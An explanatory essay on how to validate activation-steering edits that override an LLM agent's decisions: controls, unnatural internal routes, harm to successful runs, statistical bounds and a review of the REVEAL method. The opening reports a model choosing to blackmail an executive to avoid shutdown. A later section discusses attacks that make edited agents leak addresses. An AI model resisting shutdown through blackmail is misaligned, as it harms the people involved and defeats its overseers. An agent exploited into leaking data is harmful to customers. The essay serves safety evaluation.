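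## How could such edits be validated before anyone relies on them?

An edit can look successful when it has only broken the model. In one informal experiment, a researcher gave Gemma 3 12B a scenario in which it faced shutdown and could blackmail an executive to prevent it. The unedited model chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs. The researcher found a direction that predicted this choice and ablated it at all 48 layers, and blackmail fell to 0%. But in all 15 runs the edited model only repeated a few junk tokens until it reached the length limit, so it could not have written a threatening email.

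Someone who recorded only the blackmail rate would have reported a complete success. A tester can instead sort every output by whether the agent took the intended action, coherently did something else, or produced nonsense. Suppose 100 edited copies of the shop's agent produce 60 searches, 10 answers from memory and 30 broken outputs. The agent searched in 60% of cases, but a tester who dropped the broken outputs would report 86%. An edit fails this test if the edited agent produces noticeably more broken outputs than the unedited one, no matter how often it takes the intended action. Someone also has to read a sample of the outputs, because software can find a valid search call in text that otherwise makes no sense.

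### Controls for an apparent flip

The blackmail experiment also shows why a flip rate means little without a control. In an early version, subtracting the decision direction seemed to reduce blackmail, but a random push of the same size reduced it just as much. The researcher later steered along a direction that ran from desperate to calm. A strong push toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of outputs coherent, while four random directions of the same size left none coherent, so the direction mattered at that strength. At half the strength, blackmail fell from 67% to 13% and every output stayed coherent, but the researcher had no random control for this more useful setting.

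One random vector isn't enough as a control, since it may happen to affect the behavior. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering a model toward or away from a category of story events labeled "social". The single random direction used for comparison lowered the measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the steering strengths. The chosen direction still moved it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so the main result held, but a weaker effect might not have.

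A random vector can also be too weak a control, because two vectors of the same length may disturb the model to very different degrees. Raj therefore added two stricter controls. One used the same examples and procedure to build the vector but shuffled the labels, which removed the examples' connection with the trait. The other used vectors matched to the steering vector by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Neither kind had much effect on the traits. An override fails if its flip rate isn't clearly above the highest rate from controls like these.

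The operator should also test a vector for an unrelated decision, such as whether to greet the customer by name. If that vector also makes the agent search, the search vector may work by disrupting whatever the agent was about to do. Conversely, the operator should apply the search vector while the agent is choosing between a refund and store credit. If that choice changes, the edit isn't specific to searching.

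An override might also succeed only because it makes the first token of the tool's name more likely, as the last-layer edits to tool names apparently did. To check this, the operator can leave the hidden states unchanged and raise that token's score at the output until the agent searches as often as it did under the edit. If the rest of the task also proceeds as it did then, there is no evidence that the edit did more than change a word, and the operator might as well use the simpler method.

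Another check is to change the labels. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested the same vectors with several ways of labeling the answers and compared them with five random vectors. The average effect on a standardized scale was 4.9 with the original labels, 5.5 with direct answers, and almost exactly zero with reversed labels. A vector that pushes partly toward a meaning and partly toward a label could produce this pattern, because reversing the labels makes the two pushes oppose each other. The shop's operator could swap the names of the search tool and another tool. If the edited agent then follows the old name to the wrong tool, the edit fails this check.

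### Edits that work through unnatural states

An edit can pass all of these tests and still work through a route that the unedited model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. For a simplified version of their argument, suppose the agent's internal state consists of two numbers. The first is 2 when the agent searches and 0 when it answers from memory, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would trigger a search if it rose above 0.5.

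The hidden state is therefore (2, 0) in a run with a search and (0, 0) in the current run. Copying the whole state gives (2, 0), and the agent's behavior doesn't change. But if a researcher copies only the part along the direction (1, 1), the state becomes (1, 1) and the agent searches. The size of this edit depends on the first number, which the model ignores, but the edit triggers a search by changing the second number, which normally never varies.

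Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a real model whose task was to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. A trained edit along one direction in one component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying all of that component's activations had little effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They blamed the cases found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the edits.

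An ordinary difference of means can have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-unit network that answers "A" if any unit is active. Natural examples of A activate the first or second unit, and those of B activate none. Adding the difference of means to one of the B examples changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural example activates.

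They then extended the network with a third answer, C, that depends on a context value. Without the edit, the network never answers C while this value is below 1, but with the edit it answers C as soon as the value exceeds 0.75. A tester who tried only values below 0.75 would see the edit work as intended.

### Detecting an unnatural route

Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones is a poor way to detect whether the edit works through an unnatural route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which edits depended on them. On a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at picking out the edits that succeeded through a planted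 pathway, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where chance is 0.5.

A more successful test forces neurons in the layers after the edit back into the range they have in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

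In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits and 0.2% of difference-of-means edits relied on out-of-range neurons. This is encouraging for simple steering vectors, but the check for such reliance caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

Trained edits seem riskier. When Liu and Chen trained edits on the "he" or "she" task with the more visible pathways in place, 81 to 100% of the successes relied mainly on those pathways. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing a trained edit with a copy of the whole natural state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of a state's parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state from a run with a search raises the score for searching by 1, then a trained edit that copies one part can raise it by 3 only if copying the rest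 would lower it by 2.

In one of their examples, a trained edit just before the output moved a model's judgment of a movie review three times as far as the whole-state copy did. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the edit to match the natural effect instead of rewarding it for a larger one. An override based on a trained vector, like the one in *REACT*, fails this comparison if its effect is clearly larger than that of the natural state of an unedited copy that chose to search.

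Whether that failure should rule out an override depends on what the override is for. An operator who wants a search may not care how the edit produces one, and Liu and Chen accept that an unnatural mechanism may be fine if the only claim is that the edit controls the behavior. The mechanism matters more when the edit is supposed to prevent an unsafe action. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that a trained edit could suppress a behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use and leave the model's own mechanism in place. The behavior might return in a context that nobody tested. Both studies copied states between short prompts, so their figures don't apply directly to steering an agent.

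### Measuring harm to runs that would have succeeded

These tests concern the decision itself, but an operator also needs to know how an edit affects the rest of the task. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has the best design to copy, but its interventions were messages inserted into the agent's context, so the results aren't evidence about activation edits.

The study used two agents, running on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and three benchmarks: operating simulated apps, doing household tasks in a text game, and shopping online. It first collected 1,864 trajectories without interventions. At every step except the last of each trajectory, it then inserted one of four kinds of message and let the agent finish the task. The message could be the agent's own reflection on its progress, a critique, a next action written by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures.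 This produced about 82,000 counterfactual continuations, recorded in a stepwise outcome table where each entry is the final score with the message minus the final score without it.

The table includes runs that had already succeeded, where an intervention can only do harm or make no difference. On the app tasks, a message at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 is success. Testing only on failed runs would have missed this harm.

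Signals of failure were also poor guides to when to edit. A classifier that combined 14 measures of the model's uncertainty distinguished failed runs from successful ones moderately well, scoring up to 0.73. But the measures that best detected failure were not the best at finding steps where an edit would help. Even the most useful measure's ranking of the steps in a failed run correlated only weakly with the benefit of editing at each step, typically at 0.15.

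Finding the agent's mistake didn't show the best step to intervene. In runs that a message could rescue, the first error usually came in the last third of the run, while intervening helped most in the middle. An operator who triggers an override whenever a probe predicts failure could therefore correctly identify a failing run but edit it at the wrong step.

Li and colleagues instead trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and set a harm budget, which limits how often the monitor may intervene in runs that would have succeeded. With a budget of 10%, they set the threshold so that the monitor would intervene in about 10% of the successful training runs. They chose budgets between 5% and 30%, and describe them as "calibrated, not guaranteed". The monitor improved the average score in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Intervening in every run lowered Qwen's score on the app tasks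 by 9.9 points.

This budget limits how often the monitor intervenes, but it doesn't directly limit harm. If the monitor intervenes in 10% of otherwise successful runs and ruins a quarter of those, it ruins 2.5% of all otherwise successful runs. If an override can send money, an operator would want a limit on the share of runs it ruins.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents had benefited just from another try. They returned an agent to the same step without inserting a message and subtracted any change this produced from the monitor's gain. On the household tasks, when the monitor could review a finished run before intervening, it raised Qwen's success rate from 52.5% to 78.4%. About a third of that 25.9-point gain came from rerunning the task, which left 17.3 points.

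### The same experiment for overrides

An operator could run this experiment on the shop's agent by recording ordinary cases and finding every step where the agent is about to answer from memory. Each of these steps becomes a branch point. The tester restores the transcript, the tools and the customer's records as they were at that moment, then continues the case in six ways:

| Branch | What happens at the chosen step | Why it is needed |
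|---|---|---|
| No edit | The agent continues normally | It shows what would have happened anyway |
| Edit | The software adds the search vector | This is the override under test |
| Control vector | The software adds a matched random vector | Any large push might have the same effect |
| Message | The software inserts an instruction to search | Plain text might work as well |
| Blocked action | The software returns an error instead of sending the reply | Controlling the agent from outside might be enough |
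| Rollback | The software removes the agent's latest reasoning and lets it choose again | Another try might be all the agent needs |

The operator has to set the edit's strength beforehand on separate cases run inside the agent, since the midpoint can shift between chat and agent. Adding the token-only and state-only versions from *REACT* would show whether any lasting effect passes through the text or the cache.

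Each branch needs several continuations with different random seeds, because a single run can fail by chance and make the edit look harmful. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a task, with chance alone determining which ones, and a tester keeps only the successful attempts. If the tester reruns those without any edit, 30% will fail. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by averaging several continuations after an intervention and several from the same point without one. They used the comparison to train a second model that intervenes in an agent's work, again through the agent's inputs and not its activations.

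For an override, the harm at one branch point is:

harm = share of unedited continuations that succeed − share of edited continuations that succeed

If 18 of 20 unedited continuations succeed and 15 of 20 edited ones do, the estimated harm is 15 percentage points. The standard error is about 12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 100 similar branch points reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points. With six branches at each point and 20 seeds per branch, that requires 12,000 continuations, about a seventh of the number that Li and colleagues ran.

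The tester should record five outcomes and fix the limits before seeing any results:

| Outcome | How to measure it | The edit fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flip | The share of continuations in which the agent searches at this step | The share isn't clearly higher than with no edit and with the control vectors |
| Persistence | Whether the agent ignores the policy page and answers from memory within the next five steps | This happens more often than after the inserted message |
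| Contradictions | Judges compare later messages with earlier promises and the shop's records | They find more contradictions than after the inserted message |
| Side effects | Staged requests later in the case, such as a stranger asking for an address | Any protected behavior gets worse by more than the agreed limit |
| Final task score | Whether the customer's case ends correctly | The average harm exceeds the budget in cases the unedited agent usually handles well |

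Judges shouldn't know which branch they are reading. The cross-effect matrix described earlier could help the tester choose which side effects to test for. The persistence test also needs some cases that the policy page doesn't settle, because an agent that returns to its own knowledge in those cases has done nothing wrong.

An override could pass all five tests and still be unnecessary. If the inserted message makes the agent search just as reliably and does no more harm, the operator should use the message instead, because it stays visible in the log.

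### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the tester runs 300 independent cases with the override and finds no serious harm, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The true rate could still be above zero. If the chance of harm is p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

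With 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. That sounds low, but an agent may receive many overrides. At 1% per override, the chance of at least one harm in 50 overrides is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

So 300 clean runs can't rule out a 39% chance of serious harm over 50 overrides, though the actual risk may be much lower. The tester would need about 2,900 clean runs to bring the upper bound for 50 overrides below 5%. A single harmful run among the 300 would raise the upper bound per override from 1% to about 1.6%.

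The runs also have to be independent. Ten seeds on each of 30 cases produce 300 runs, but if every seed of the same case tends to go the same way, they provide about as much evidence as 30 independent runs. With 30 runs and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 10%. Adding varied cases therefore helps more than adding seeds to the same ones.

These figures apply to harms that are easy to recognize and almost never happen without the edit. A small drop in the ordinary success rate is much harder to detect. Testers would need about 200 independent runs per branch to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, but nearly 15,000 to detect a fall from 90% to 89%. Comparing branches that start from the same point can reduce the number of runs needed.

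### Rare cases and deliberate attacks

Testing an override on ordinary cases can bound its failure rate only for similar cases. If one email in 10,000 contains wording that makes the override dangerous, a test with 300 emails has only a 3% chance of including one. A shop that handles 10,000 emails a week would get about one such email a week.

An attacker who discovers that a certain phrase makes the edited agent give out addresses will use that phrase every time, so its frequency in ordinary email no longer matters. Such side effects can be hard to notice beforehand. For example, steering toward valid JSON also made attacks more successful. Grant and colleagues point out that finding every dormant change would mean testing every possible context, which isn't feasible.

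The operator needs a separate test in which people or other models search for inputs that make the edit harmful. They should try to trigger the edit when it isn't wanted, block it when it is, and exploit the agent in the steps that follow. The edit fails the test if an attack works substantially more often with it than without it. Passing is evidence only about the attacks they tried, so the operator still needs limits outside the model, such as a maximum refund that no edit can change.

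The operator should run all of these tests both with the cache kept between steps and with it cleared, and repeat them after any change that requires recalibrating the edit's strength.

### How REVEAL measures up

In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) published one of the few methods for steering agents through whole tasks. They collected attempts by a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, at a set of tasks and replayed the text through a smaller model. They then matched moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task and averaged the differences in how the smaller model's hidden states changed over each response. This gave them one steering vector for each model and benchmark.

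While the agent works, the software adds this vector once before every response, at the last token of the prompt. This is an activation edit, and the agents finished their tasks with it in place. But the vector is the same at every step and is meant to improve the agent's work in general, so it doesn't override any particular choice.

The researchers tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks at a computer's command line, and on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the agents answered with tools:

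| Agent's model | Terminal-Bench, no edit | Terminal-Bench, REVEAL | Exam, no edit | Exam, REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 of 89 | 35 of 89 | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 of 89 | 23 of 89 | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 89 | 9 of 89 | 7.8% | 12.0% |

The edit improved results in all six comparisons, including those on GPT-OSS-20B, which had resisted single-layer edits to particular moves. It also cut Qwen's tool calls on Terminal-Bench from 48 to 28 per task. But the individual gains on that benchmark are small. Even if the edit turned five of Qwen's failures into passes and no passes into failures, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

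The method meets some of the tests above:

| Test | What Du and colleagues did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Final task score | They ran every task to the end and compared it with the unedited agent | Yes |
| Comparison with text | They gave the agents a written policy on using feedback, and REVEAL scored higher in all six comparisons | Yes |
| Matched random vectors | They compared REVEAL with a simpler steering vector but not with random ones | No |
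| New tasks | They built the vectors from tasks in the evaluation set, with none held out | No |
| Reading the outputs | They describe one task in detail, in which the edited agent checked an ambiguity that the unedited one had ignored | Partly |
| Harm to successful runs | They report total scores, which combine rescued and ruined tasks | No |
| Side effects | They report scores by subject and the cost of each run, but not refusals, privacy or honesty | No |
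| Immediate flip and persistence | The edit has no single target action | Doesn't apply |

Without a comparison against random vectors, it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the direction. Du and colleagues built the simpler steering vector from the same kind of attempts without matching individual moments, and it still achieved part of the gain. On Terminal-Bench, REVEAL solved only one to three more tasks than this simpler vector.

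The total scores also obscure some losses. Gemma's score on the exam's physics questions fell from 22% to 18% with the edit, so it missed at least two questions that it had answered correctly without the edit. Qwen lost at least one engineering question in the same way. The agents' answers involve some randomness, so these losses might have occurred without any edit. Only repeated runs with and without the edit could show whether it caused them.

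Du and colleagues could fill two of the gaps with little extra work. They could rerun Terminal-Bench with several random vectors of the same length, and report separate scores for the tasks that supplied no examples. For Qwen, the 124 attempts used to build the vector came from only 33 of the 89 tasks, so they could check whether the gain holds on the other 56.
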